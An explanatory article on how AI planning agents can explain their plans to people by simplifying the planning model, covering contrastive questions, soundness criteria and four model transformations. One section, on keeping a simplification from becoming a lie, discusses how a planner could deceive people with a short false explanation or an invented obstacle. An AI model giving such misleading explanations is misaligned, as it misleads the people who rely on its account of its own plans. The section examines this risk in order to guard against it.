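# Explaining an AI agent's plans to people by simplifying the model behind them

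## Why an agent's plan can be hard to follow

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions ahead of time. A planning program, or planner, takes a description of a task and searches for a course of action that reaches a goal. Planners are used in areas such as robotics, logistics and automated drilling. People who have to approve a plan, or work beside the machine that carries it out, often want to know why the planner chose it. That can be hard to answer even when all the information is available, because the planner may have compared far more possibilities than a person can. One way to answer is explanation by model simplification, which gives the person a smaller version of the task description in which the answer to their question still holds and is easier to see.

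### Plans, policies and planning models

Suppose a household robot has to bring a cup of coffee from the kitchen to someone in the study. The cup is on a tray that the robot needs both hands to carry, the study door is shut, and the hall outside has nowhere to put a tray down. The robot walks to the study door without the coffee, opens it, walks back, and only then picks up the tray. The first trip looks pointless to someone watching from the kitchen.

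The description that the robot plans with is its planning model. In the form that Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025), in *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, use, it has these parts:

- Facts, each either true or false at a given moment: the robot is in the kitchen, its hands are free, the study door is open, the cup is full. Settling every fact one way or the other gives one possible situation (the technical word is "state").
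- Actions. Each has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. To open the door, the robot must be in the hall with its hands free. The effect is an open door.
- Probabilities, where an action can turn out in more than one way. Say that carrying the tray to the hall leaves the cup full nine times in ten and spills the coffee the tenth time.
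- Costs. Let every action here cost one minute.
- A starting situation and a goal, which is a full cup on the desk.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. The robot's plan has seven: walk to the hall, open the door, walk back, pick up the tray, carry it to the hall, carry it into the study, set it on the desk. It takes seven minutes and works nine times in ten, since a fixed sequence makes no provision for a spill. A policy does. It is a rule that says which action to take in each situation, so it can include going back to the kitchen with an empty cup, refilling it and setting out again. If the robot follows that policy the coffee always arrives in the end, after 7 minutes and 20 seconds on average. (A spill costs three extra minutes, and counting repeat spills there is one for every nine deliveries.)

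The coffee plan is easy to check, but models grow quickly. Each extra fact doubles the number of possible situations, so a model with *n* facts has 2^*n* of them. Twenty facts, such as whether each of twenty doors is open or shut, give 1,048,576 situations. Someone who spent one second on each would need about twelve days without sleep. In most models some combinations cannot occur (the robot is never in two rooms at once), but ruling them out also takes work. A policy picks an action for every situation. With just two actions available in each of these 1,048,576 situations, the number of possible policies has more than 300,000 digits.

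Planners do not list all of this either. They use shortcuts, but the problem is still hard. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, point out that even when actions have no random effects, planning is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which no known method stays fast as the problems grow. A planner with limited time and memory may therefore miss a plan that exists. A person checking its work by hand is in a much worse position, and printing out the plan does not help much because the printout gives the steps without the reasons for them.

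### One decision and a sequence of decisions

Much of the research on explaining AI developed around outputs other than plans. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern field largely to a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. Many early advances concerned "single-shot" systems, such as a neural network that sorts images into categories. A common explanation for such a system is feature attribution, which scores each input by how much it influenced the output. It might show that a loan decision depended mostly on the applicant's income and debts, or highlight the patch of pixels that most influenced a picture's classification.

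For the robot's first step, attribution would presumably identify the shut door and the free hands as the inputs that did most to send it into the hall. That is correct, but it doesn't tell the watcher in the kitchen why the robot went there, which is that five steps later it will come back with both hands full and need the door to be open already. Baier and colleagues make the same point about policies that a neural network has learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Attribution may show which features influenced the choice of an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent will deal with what might follow from it.

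People face the same limit when they explain things to each other. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish explaining by pointing from explaining in words or other symbols. Pointing works for a picture that both parties can see. But to explain by pointing why you took an earlier flight than your friend expected, you would have to pick out parts of an imaginary video of everything the two of you had witnessed.

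*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also gives some direct evidence from AI agents. It applied attribution to single predictions and to multi-step runs of agents built on large language models. Attribution gave stable rankings of the inputs for single predictions (a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but it could not reliably diagnose what had gone wrong in the agents' runs. This supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because diagnosing a failure is a narrower task than explaining a sound plan to a user.

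A chain of causal links shows the purpose of an action. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, describe this as one of the best-known ways to explain why an action is in a plan. You start from the action, find the later action whose precondition it supplies, and repeat until you reach the goal. For example, the robot opens the door so that it can carry the tray into the study, and it carries the tray there so that it can put the coffee on the desk.

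A chain like this explains why the plan works. Krarup and colleagues distinguish this from explaining why the plan is a good one, which is much harder for a person to follow. Someone can accept every link and still wonder whether there was a quicker way. Calling a plan the best is a claim about how it compares with all the plans the robot did not choose.

Baier and colleagues want researchers to treat explaining sequences of decisions as a single subject. It is currently split between planning, reinforcement learning and robotics, and ideas spread slowly between these fields. Model reconciliation, which corrects a person's mistaken beliefs about the task, is well established in planning but hardly used in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning researchers have put much effort into conveying a whole policy to people, while planning researchers have done less of this, although plans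 can run to hundreds or thousands of steps. Baier and colleagues also list three things to explain: the decisions, the algorithm that produced them, and the environment as the agent represents it. Model simplification mostly explains the decisions. It uses the planning model rather than the planner's inner workings, which would probably satisfy an end user but might not satisfy a developer debugging the planner.

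### Three reasons for not following a plan

The person watching in the kitchen could be puzzled for quite different reasons. Sreedharan (2023), in *Human-Aware AI*, names three asymmetries between an AI system and its user: knowledge, vocabulary and inferential capability.

A gap in the watcher's knowledge is the easiest cause to picture. The watcher may think the study door is open, or that the robot can carry a tray with one hand, and one sentence is enough to correct either mistake.

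A gap in vocabulary arises when the agent represents its task only as long lists of numbers, with nothing a person would recognise as "the door is open". *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by building a second, symbolic model of the task from concepts that people use. This model doesn't have to describe the whole task. If it covers the situations that occur in the two plans being compared, whichever plan is better in the agent's model is also better in the symbolic one.

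A person can know all the facts and understand all the words, yet still not see why a plan is right. For example, an agent might have to deliver several trays in an office building with twenty doors and two lifts. Even with the complete planning model, a person watching the agent cannot do the search that the planner did. Model simplification addresses this inferential gap, which is the difference in the effort that the agent and the person need to establish the same conclusion from the same model.

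The distinction matters because a person who lacks a fact needs more information, while a person who cannot get through the reasoning already has more than they can use. Showing the second person the planner's search record would make the plan even harder to follow.

A plan is often hard to follow for more than one reason. Chakraborti and colleagues note that the original work on model reconciliation assumed a person who reasons as well as the planner, and that later work had to drop this assumption. It can also be hard to tell from a person's question which reason applies. Krarup and colleagues say they cannot know whether a user who questions an action is puzzled by it, thinks it is a mistake, or is just curious how the planner found it.

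### Asking "why not?"

The user can supply an alternative by asking a contrastive question, which has the form "why this and not that?" The "that" is called the foil, and it is the plan or policy the person expected instead. People often leave the foil unsaid, so the answer can address a different one. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "That's where the money is." He explained why he robbed banks rather than something else, but the question was presumably why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them.

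To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people with no background in planning three animations: a family crossing a river, six packages travelling by truck and aeroplane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote down 168 questions. All but 11 were "why" questions, and 151 (89.9%) fitted one of seven contrastive forms. The most common form, with 75 questions, asked why the plan includes an action rather than leaving it out. Another 35 questions asked why the plan uses one action rather than a different one at a particular point. The instructions encouraged such questions, because for two of the animations they told people to ask only about decisions or actions in the plan. But the first animation had no such limit, and 65 of the 67 questions about it were "why" questions. "Why did it do that?" counts as contrastive only if one reads "rather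 than not doing it" into it. The study is therefore good evidence that people ask about particular choices, but weaker evidence that they have a worked-out alternative in mind.

A plan is easier to explain when the question states a foil. "Why this plan?" is also contrastive, as Chakraborti and colleagues observe, but its unspoken foil is every other plan. With ten actions to choose from, there are ten million seven-step sequences, plus the shorter and longer ones, and a full answer has to address every one that might do better. "Why didn't you take the coffee straight there?" has only one foil. The answer needs three facts: the tray takes both hands, the door takes a free hand, and there is nowhere in the hall to put the tray down. It can leave out the risk of a spill, the refill and the time taken. Some questions fall in between, such as "Why didn't you use the lift?", whose foils are all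 the plans that use the lift.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. It found that contrastive explanations were significantly shorter than full ones, and that their median length did not grow as the full explanations grew. In a test with people, the evidence that participants preferred the contrastive explanations was patchy and varied with the scenario. There was stronger evidence that these explanations raised trust, confidence that the system was correct, and understanding, though participants rated their own understanding and were not tested on it. These benefits depend on the explanation using the foil (the alternative to the agent's action) that the user had in mind, and one suggested safeguard is to have the user state it.

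Even a well-chosen foil does not always make the answer easy to see. Krarup and colleagues turn the user's question into a constraint, add it to the planning model, run the planner again and compare the new plan with the old one. If the new plan is worse, the differences are the explanation. If it is better, the system should acknowledge that. But sometimes the planner finds no plan that meets the constraint. For instance, a robot required to hold the tray from the start can never open the door. Their system then reports the failure and leaves the user to interpret it. The question is narrower, but the user would have to search a model as big as before to find the reason.

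The hardest case is a task that the agent cannot do at all. The 2025 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues opens with a robot chef that is asked for a cake and replies that it can't bake one. When the user asks why, the foil is every policy the robot could follow, so the question does nothing to narrow the search. The full model includes the robot's arm movements and the chance of various slips. Even without those details, the cake is impossible, because the robot has no whisk and so cannot mix the batter. Ignoring slips and limits on movement only makes the task easier, so a cake that is impossible in the reduced model is also impossible in the full one. The robot can therefore show the user a model that contains little more than the mixing step and its need for a whisk, and walk through one attempt that fails at that step.

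## Theory: defining the gap and a sound simplification

Sreedharan and colleagues build a general theory from cases like the robot chef's. The theory has to specify what a person must check to get an answer, how much work the checking takes, and which changes to the model reduce that work while keeping the answer correct. The researchers had little earlier work to build on. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022), a survey of how people and AI agents model each other, found that most research traced disagreements between the two to differences in knowledge. Some work dealt with differences in reasoning ability, but the survey described most of it as being in its infancy.

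### From a question to a bound

In the theory, a question consists of the policy the agent chose and a set of foils. If the agent has reported that a task is impossible, an empty symbol takes the place of the missing policy.

The theory assumes that the agent has planned correctly, so no policy in its model is better than the one it chose. A policy is better if it has a higher chance of reaching the goal or, where the chances are equal, a lower cost. Answering a question therefore always means showing that the foils are less likely to reach the goal than the chosen policy, or that they are equally likely to reach it and their cost is no lower.

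That turns the question into a claim about a bound, the explanatory criterion. It takes one of three forms:

- No policy costs less than a certain amount.
- No policy has any chance of reaching the goal.
- No policy has more than a certain chance of reaching the goal.

Sreedharan and colleagues argue that these cover every contrastive question such an agent could answer. The second is a special case of the third, with the level set at zero. They list it separately because people who are not comfortable with probabilities can still ask why something is impossible, and because more kinds of simplification work for it. The bound can come from the question ("Why does this take more than ten minutes?") or from the agent's own policy. If someone asks why the robot didn't take the lift, the bound is the cost of the robot's own route.

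The paper defines satisfying a criterion in two ways that don't fit together well. Under the first definition, the chosen policy meets the bound and the foils do not. Under the second, every policy that the model allows meets the bound. The three forms above use the second definition. It also works for questions about particular foils, because one can restrict the model to those foils and check the bound there.

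### The gap as a difference in time

To describe how hard a criterion is to check, Sreedharan and colleagues introduce a function called Comp. Comp(*M*, *k*) is the time a reasoner takes to establish whether criterion *k* holds in model *M*. If the reasoner cannot establish it at all, Comp is infinite. The agent and the person each have their own version, and there is an inferential gap between them when

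Comp_system(*M*, *k*) ≠ Comp_person(*M*, *k*).

Strictly, this definition counts any difference in either direction, and two reasoners will almost never take exactly the same time. The theory focuses on cases where the agent is faster. The gap also depends on the model and the criterion. The same person might never manage to check a claim about a whole office building, but check one about a single corridor in a few seconds. An explanation can give the person a different model to reason about, though it can't make them a faster reasoner.

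### Which changes to the model are safe

A transformation is any function that takes one planning model and returns another. It is simplifying for a given person and criterion if the new model has a lower Comp_person than the old one. This definition alone allows almost any new model, including a model of some other task.

The theory therefore also requires a transformation to be sound. A transformation is sound for a criterion *k* if *k* holds in the original model whenever it holds in the new one. This requirement is weak, because the agent only has to explain criteria that are true in its own model, the original, and any transformation is sound for those. For example, a robot explaining why it avoided the lift could describe a building with no lift. This transformation is sound for the criterion that no lift route takes less than 12 minutes, because that is true in both the described building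 and the real one.

Universal soundness closes this loophole by requiring that *every* criterion that holds in the new model also holds in the original, including ones nobody has asked about. The model without a lift fails this requirement because "no policy can reach the goal by lift" is true in that model but false in the real building.

Under these definitions, the best explanation is the minimal explanatory model. It is made by applying a combination of universally sound transformations to the original model that leaves the person with the least work while still meeting the criterion. The simplest way to find it is to try every combination, but each extra transformation doubles the number of combinations, and testing each combination means solving a planning problem.

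Suppose a robot carries the post from the ground floor to an office upstairs. It uses the ramp, which takes 12 minutes, but a colleague expected it to use the lift. The quickest lift route takes 15 minutes: 9 travelling, 4 waiting for the lift and 2 unlocking a security door. The criterion is that no lift route takes less than 12 minutes.

| What the model leaves out | Quickest lift route | Does the criterion hold? |
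|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 minutes | Yes |
| The lock on the door | 13 minutes | Yes |
| The wait for the lift | 11 minutes | No |
| Both | 9 minutes | No |

If the robot leaves out the lock, the colleague has one less thing to think about and can still see that the lift is slower. If it leaves out the wait, the lift seems faster, so the robot can't use that model to answer the question and has to reject it. Leaving out the wait is still sound, because soundness only rules out a criterion that holds in the simplified model and fails in the original, and here it is the other way round. The 11-minute model doesn't imply anything false about what is impossible.

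The bound stays at 12 minutes even if the simplification also makes the ramp look quicker. Comparing the two routes' reduced times wouldn't show which is really quicker, because a simplification can take more time off one route than off the other. So the simplified model shows that the lift takes at least 12 minutes, but not that the ramp really takes 12. The colleague has to accept that figure or check it by adding up the steps of the robot's route, which is usually much less work than checking every alternative.

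### Why "impossible" carries over and "possible" does not

Every universally sound simplification is optimistic, meaning that the lowest cost of any policy is never higher, and the highest chance of success never lower, than in the original model. Let *J* be the lowest cost in the original model and *J′* the lowest cost in the simplified one. The criterion "no policy costs less than *X*" holds in the original model exactly when *J* ≥ *X*, and in the simplified model exactly when *J′* ≥ *X*. Universal soundness requires that, for every *X*, if *J′* ≥ *X* then *J* ≥ *X*. Setting *X* equal to *J′* gives *J* ≥ *J′*. The same reasoning about the highest chance of success, *P* in the original model and *P′* in the simplified one, gives *P′* ≥ *P*.

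The converse also holds, so a transformation is universally sound if it never raises the lowest cost or reduces the best chance of success. Sreedharan and colleagues show this for the four transformations they use: removing facts, ignoring chance, replacing the goal with an intermediate one, and removing parts of the model that are irrelevant to the question.

Because of this, any problem found in a simplified model also exists in the full one. If the lift takes 13 minutes when the door has no lock, it takes at least 13 minutes when the door has one. Likewise, if the chef's cake is impossible in the simplified model, it is impossible in the full one. But a plan that always works in a simplified model may still fail in the full one. The seven-step coffee plan from earlier always works in a model without spills, but in the hall it spills the coffee one time in ten.

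This limits what the method can explain. It suits questions like "Why can't you do this?" and "Why not do it that way?", whose answers set a minimum on cost or a maximum on the chance of success. Answering "How do you know your plan will work?" requires a minimum on the chance of success, which a sound simplification can't provide. A simplification that only made the task harder could provide one, but the framework doesn't include simplifications of that kind.

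### What the person receives

The finished explanation has up to three parts. It states the criterion, unless the context makes it obvious, and describes the simplified model. It also includes an explanatory witness, which is extra information that helps a person see why the criterion holds, since this may not be clear even in a small model. Sreedharan and colleagues sort witnesses into proofs, examples and counterfactuals.

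A proof would settle the matter, but one that is both exact and readable is very hard to produce. Researchers have mostly tried proofs that skip steps. For instance, an agent might report the expected cost of each possible next action, which shows that its choice has the lowest cost but not how the costs were calculated.

An example is a plan, or one run of a policy, that demonstrates the criterion. The robot could describe the 13-minute lift route to the colleague step by step. If that is the only lift route and nothing in it depends on chance, this amounts to a proof. If there are forty routes, one slow route doesn't show that the others are slow, and where chance is involved, a single run may be unlucky. The person has to use the simplified model to see why the example is typical. Examples are still common. Sreedharan and colleagues used a single run as the witness in their own user study,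 and they also count as examples causal chains and the alternative plans that Krarup and colleagues generate from a user's question.

A counterfactual shows a case where the criterion would fail, such as "If the lift were already waiting, it would be quicker than the ramp." This can show the person which detail matters, but it is also a claim about what is possible, and such a claim can be true in a simplified model but false in the full one. Suppose the robot has left out the lock and says that the lift would be quicker if it came two minutes sooner. That is true in the simplified model, where the lift route would then take 11 minutes, but in the real building it would take 13 and the ramp would still be quicker. So an agent that offers counterfactuals needs to check them against its full model.

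### Nobody can compute a person's Comp

The theory defines both "simplifying" and "minimal" in terms of Comp_person, a function nobody knows how to calculate. Calculating it would take an accurate model of how a particular person reasons. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest four substitutes.

One approach is to use a psychological model of how people decide. Candidates include prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risky choices, and models of decision-makers with limited memory. Sreedharan and colleagues say that work on these models is still at an early stage and that they know of none they could apply directly to their problem.

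Another is to learn Comp from data about people. Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no method that could learn a function of the right form, but *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) describes a way to estimate a related quantity, how much computation someone puts into a decision. It treats the person as running a known procedure, such as a search through possible chess moves, and infers from their behaviour how long they let it run. It predicted people's routes, utterances and chess moves at least as well as the usual approach, which treats people as perfect reasoners with random noise added. This is close to what the theory needs, but Comp is about the effort people would need to check someone else's claim, rather than the effort they put into their own choices.

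*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) comes closer to measuring time. It presents Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, and uses Centaur's uncertainty about each choice to predict how long people took to respond. Across nearly four million response times, these predictions accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 77% for conventional cognitive models. But checking that no plan meets a bound is a different kind of task from those in the experiments.

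The third substitute is a computational proxy. A system can run a solver on the simplified model and use the solver's running time in place of the time a person would need, or it can use the length of the model's description or of a typical run. These are easy to measure, but they are only useful if what is hard for a machine is also hard for a person.

Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, tested a version of that assumption using mathematical measures of how hard a problem is for any method, rather than solver times. In one task, people had up to 40 seconds to decide whether there was a route through 20 cities no longer than a given length, which is much like checking whether any lift route takes less than 12 minutes. Other participants had to decide whether they could set some switches so that every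 light came on, or whether a set of items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. One measure, the distance between the target and the best achievable result, explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between problems in the route task, 47% in the weight task and only 17% in the switch task. People also took longer over route problems that were harder by this measure, but the link with time was inconclusive for the switch task.

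So how hard a problem is for a machine gives some indication of how hard it is for people, but how much depends on the task. In the study's two tasks where people could choose how long to spend, they took longer when the right answer was "no, it can't be done" than when it was "yes". This matters for explanation because an explanatory criterion always requires people to confirm a "no". In the switch task, people took longer on problems with more conditions, but the number of conditions had no significant effect on accuracy. Description length may therefore be a better guide to how long an explanation takes than to whether people get it right.

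The distance measure also suggests that simplifying a model can make the person's judgement harder. Franco and colleagues found that problems were harder when the target was close to the best achievable result. In the post example, the lift actually takes 3 minutes longer than the bound, and leaving out the lock reduces this difference to 1 minute. The person has less to consider but a narrower margin to judge. The study can't show which effect is larger because it kept the size of the problems fixed within each task.

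A newer possible proxy is the amount of text a reasoning model (a language model that writes out intermediate steps) writes before it answers. MIT News reported in November 2025 that the kinds of problem that required the most processing from these models were also the ones that take people longest. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, dispute that this shows models and people reason similarly. They made one such model write more or less text on six of the original tasks, and its accuracy hardly changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as much when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people find two-digit addition harder. They raise a similar doubt about Centaur, which can repeat 256 digits perfectly in a memory test.

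A proxy for Comp doesn't have to reason as people do, as long as it predicts how long they take. But the search for a minimal explanatory model makes its prediction errors more serious. The search tries many simplified models and keeps the one with the lowest score, so it will tend to pick models that the proxy wrongly rates as easy. It could therefore pick a poor model even if the proxy is right on average.

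The last substitute avoids estimating Comp. Researchers test which transformations help people most, and the system applies those first. Sreedharan and colleagues rely mainly on this and on computational proxies. They look for models that are easier for a solver, and say that a user study determines the order of the transformations. Their search also starts by removing facts partly for a computational reason, since each fact removed halves the number of possible situations. In practice, their "minimal" model is the simplest one for a solver, with some guidance from what helped people in one experiment.

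### Keeping a simplification from becoming a lie

A short false explanation can be easier to follow than a true one. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) gives an example from a search after an earthquake. A teammate with an old map asks why a searcher is taking such a roundabout path. Rubble blocks the direct way in several places, and an honest answer has to mention them all to justify the path, so a false answer might be quicker. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017) ruled out false explanations by requiring every explanation to be compatible with the planner's own model, and warned that without this rule a planner could deceive people.

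Model simplification can't follow the rule strictly, because even leaving out the lock on the door makes the model differ from the planner's. Sreedharan and colleagues considered requiring the simplified model to keep the same actions and situations, or some of the same transitions between them, but decided this would be too restrictive, especially when an agent has to translate its model into concepts that people use. They instead judge an explanation by what it leads people to expect. Their first safeguard, universal soundness, ensures that the simplified model never makes something look impossible or too expensive when it isn't, since that could lead the person to stop asking about it.

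They also say that this keeps people from trusting the system too much. That is harder to accept, because a sound simplification errs toward optimism. A colleague who has seen the model without the lock might reasonably expect the robot to go through that door without stopping.

Universal soundness doesn't guarantee that the reasons given are true either. Suppose the robot blamed an invented fault that made the lift route take 13 minutes, and didn't mention the wait or the lock. The route really takes 15 minutes, so this model would make nothing look worse than it is and would pass the test. The four transformations in the paper couldn't produce this model, because they cut or rearrange the original description and never add an obstacle. But the definition itself allows it.

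The second safeguard is to tell the person that the model is a simplification and, where possible, exactly how it differs from the original. This would deal with the colleague's mistake about the door. Listing every omission would put back much of the detail that the simplification removed, but a general warning can be short. It can be that the best real plan may cost more, or be less likely to work, than the best plan in the model, which is true for any universally sound simplification.

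## Theory: four ways to simplify a planning model

Sreedharan and colleagues use four transformations: state abstraction, determinization, decomposition and local approximation. They chose these because earlier research on explanation had tried restricted versions of such methods, although they knew of none that used determinization directly for explanation. All four apply to their example of a robot chef that can't bake a cake because it has no whisk.

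The chef's full model covers everything the robot can do in the house, down to the movements of its arm. Three of its actions matter here:

- Mixing by hand requires a whisk. It gives smooth batter with probability 0.5, batter with bubbles in it with probability 0.25, and no batter at all with probability 0.25.
- Mixing with an industrial mixer requires the robot to be in a cake factory. Suppose that this always gives batter.
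- Baking requires batter and gives a cake.

The user asks why the robot can't bake a cake, so the explanatory criterion is that no policy has any chance of producing one. All four transformations are universally sound, each for a different reason. This means they never raise the lowest cost or reduce the best chance of success.

### State abstraction

In state abstraction, the system picks a set of facts and deletes them from the starting situation, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of every action. If this makes some outcomes of an action identical, the system merges them into one, adds up their probabilities and keeps the lowest of their costs.

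If the system deletes the fact that the batter has bubbles, two of the three outcomes of mixing by hand merge into one, "there is batter", with a probability of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. If smooth batter takes four minutes and bubbly batter takes six, the merged outcome gets the shorter time, four minutes. An average weighted by probability (4 minutes and 40 seconds) would be more accurate over many attempts, but using the shorter time guarantees that no single run appears to take longer than it did.

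Deleting the facts about the robot's arm has a much larger effect. It removes every precondition about where the arm is and what it can reach, so in the smaller model the robot can pick up a bowl without first moving its hand there.

For any situation *s*, let *s′* be the same situation with the deleted facts left out. As before, *J* is the lowest cost and *P* the best chance of success, but now measured from a given situation, with *J′* and *P′* for the smaller model. Sreedharan and colleagues show that

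*J′*(*s′*) ≤ *J*(*s*) and *P′*(*s′*) ≥ *P*(*s*).

Deleting facts merges several original situations into one, where the robot can do whatever it could do in any of them. This makes up for the fact that a policy for the smaller model can't respond to the deleted facts. The proof for cost starts by giving each merged situation the lowest cost among the situations it stands for. It then recalculates these costs by choosing the best action available in the smaller model. The costs can only stay the same or fall, so the lowest cost in the smaller model can't exceed the original one.

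Merging situations by a method other than deleting facts could leave an action without a single probability of success. For example, the action might succeed half the time in one of the merged situations and nine times in ten in another. Klößner, Hoffmann and colleagues (2021), in *Pattern Databases for Goal-Probability Maximization in Probabilistic Planning*, showed that deleting facts avoids this problem, because the probabilities are part of the action's description and so are the same in every situation where the action applies. Their aim was to guide a planner's search with quick overestimates of the chance of success, but an explanation also needs each action to have consistent probabilities.

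The deletion itself takes two passes through the description, one to strike out the facts and one to merge duplicate outcomes. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's size.

### Determinization

Even with fewer facts, the robot's actions can still have more than one outcome. Determinization removes chance from the model by turning each possible outcome into a separate action with the same preconditions and a certain result. Once the bubbles are gone, mixing by hand becomes two actions, "mix and get batter" and "mix and get nothing", which both still require a whisk. A planner using this model would never choose the second action, so in effect it chooses the outcome of mixing.

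Planners used this device before anyone applied it to explanation. Bonet and Geffner (2011), in *mGPT*, describe a planner that solves the determinized task first to get a quick lower bound on the cost of the real one. The bound follows from the equations for the two models. In the original, the lowest expected cost from a situation *s* is

*J*(*s*) = the minimum, over actions *a*, of [cost of *a* + the average of *J*(*s′*) over the outcomes *s′* of *a*],

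where the average weights each outcome by its probability. In the determinized model it is

*J*_det(*s*) = the minimum, over actions *a*, of [cost of *a* + the lowest *J*_det(*s′*) among the outcomes *s′* of *a*].

The lowest of several numbers is never higher than their average, so *J*_det is never higher than *J*. In the coffee delivery from earlier, the best policy took 7 minutes and 20 seconds on average because of spills. The determinized version takes 7 minutes, since the robot picks the outcome without a spill every time. The robot can therefore use this version to answer "Why can't you do it in five minutes?", but not "Why does it take more than seven?"

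Determinization is also useful for answering questions about what is impossible. If a policy has any chance of reaching the goal, at least one of its runs reaches it, and the actions in that run form a valid plan in the determinized model. So if the determinized model has no plan, no policy in the original model can reach the goal. For example, the chef can't start mixing without a whisk, so it can ignore the fact that a quarter of its mixing attempts would fail.

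Determinization is of little use for questions about intermediate probabilities. In a model without chance, a plan either reaches the goal or doesn't, so the best chance of success is always 100% or 0%. Suppose a robot succeeds at most 75% of the time and someone asks why it can't do better than 80%. The criterion "no policy has more than an 80% chance" is true in the original model but false in the determinized one, where success is certain. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that determinization is sound for such criteria too, but the proof has little practical value because a limit below 100% can hold in the determinized model only if the goal is impossible there, and then it is impossible in the original as well.

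Determinization takes a single pass through the description but can make it longer. If no action has more than *K* possible outcomes, the new model can have up to *K* times as many actions. Each new action is simpler to read, and the reader no longer has to combine probabilities.

### Decomposition

A plan for the whole cake may still be long. Decomposition shortens it by replacing the final goal with a landmark, a fact that must become true at some point in every run that reaches that goal. Having batter is a landmark for having a cake, so a robot that can't make batter can explain why without mentioning the oven.

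This is sound because every successful run contains a shorter run that ends at the landmark. No action has a negative cost, so reaching the landmark can't cost more than finishing the task. Reaching it also can't be less likely than finishing, since some runs may reach the landmark and then fail.

Landmarks can make a search much shorter. A planner that tries every sequence of actions, shortest first, takes time proportional to *b*^*d*, where *b* is the number of choices at each step and *d* is the number of steps to the goal. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) points out that *k* evenly spaced landmarks reduce this to *k* × *b*^(*d*/*k*) in the best case. With three choices and twelve steps, four landmarks cut the figure from 531,441 to 108. An explanation needs only one landmark, because the user never has to check what happens after it. If that landmark comes halfway through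 the twelve steps, there are 3^6 = 729 six-step sequences to consider. People don't search like this, but a shorter stretch of the task also leaves them with fewer possibilities.

Replacing the goal takes almost no time once the system has a landmark. Finding one is harder, and in tests decomposition was the slowest of the four transformations. Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia (2004) note in *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard in general as planning itself. Systems avoid this difficulty by looking for landmarks in an easier version of the task, in which a fact that has become true never becomes false again. Keyder, Richter and Helmert explain in *Sound and Complete Landmarks for And/Or Graphs* that a simple procedure can find all the causal landmarks for this easier version in polynomial time, though a full search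 might find other landmarks.

A landmark is something that every successful run has in common, but the chef has no successful runs, so every fact counts as a landmark, including ones that have nothing to do with cake. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) solved this by taking landmarks from a more abstract model in which the goal is possible. If the system deletes the fact about the whisk, the robot can bake a cake, and every plan for doing so requires batter. Deleting facts can add plans but never removes any, so any plan in the full model would also work in the abstract one and would therefore require batter too.

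Their method orders the landmarks and reports the first one that the agent can't reach. For example, a user might ask a taxi service to pick up four people in one car when a new city rule allows only two passengers at a time. To carry four passengers, the taxi must at some point hold three, so holding three is the first landmark it can't reach. The system must test the landmarks in sequence because each might be achievable alone but not after the others. For instance, a robot with one egg could make batter or a glaze, but not both.

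*Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) applies the same idea to tasks where quantities such as position change continuously. Its waypoints can be whole regions, such as a stretch of ground that a rover must cross on any valid route to its goal.

Decomposition can't show that the rest of the task would go well. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* describes this weakness in planners that aim at one landmark at a time, because reaching one can put the next, or the final goal, out of reach. A robot that puts all its butter into the batter might have none left to grease the tin. When this happens, a planner can drop the landmarks and plan directly for the final goal. An explaining system needs a similar precaution. If the user offers to buy a whisk, the robot should check the whole recipe before saying it can then bake the cake.

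### Local approximation

The model still contains actions that are irrelevant to the question. Local approximation keeps only part of the model, with its probabilities and costs unchanged. The idea comes from research on explaining machine-learning systems, where researchers can explain a classifier's decision about one input with a simple model that describes its behaviour only near that input.

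In planning, the part of the model that the system keeps has to include the starting situation and the best policies, and those policies must never lead outside that part. The smaller model then still contains the best policies for cost and for the chance of success, so it can't look worse than the original.

To find such a part, the system can work out which actions could ever apply. It starts with a list of the facts that are true at the beginning. Whenever an action's preconditions are all on the list, the system adds every fact the action could make true, and it never takes a fact off. When there is nothing left to add, it removes from the model every action whose preconditions are not all on the list. Actions can also make facts false, but ignoring this can only make more actions seem applicable, so the removed actions could never apply. The procedure takes polynomial time.

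The chef is in a house and can't get to a cake factory, so the industrial mixer can be removed from the model. This kind of pruning removes only what could never have been used, so it doesn't change the lowest plan cost or the best chance of success, but the other three transformations can make a task look easier than it is.

When the task is impossible, the rule can remove too much. The robot can't get a whisk or reach a factory, so the rule would remove mixing by hand as well as the industrial mixer. The user's model would then meet the criterion, but it wouldn't explain anything because it would contain no way even to try to make batter. In Sreedharan and colleagues' example, the explanation keeps mixing by hand and drops the industrial mixer. A sensible reason for the difference is that people expect a cook to mix by hand, but a home user wouldn't be wondering about factory equipment.

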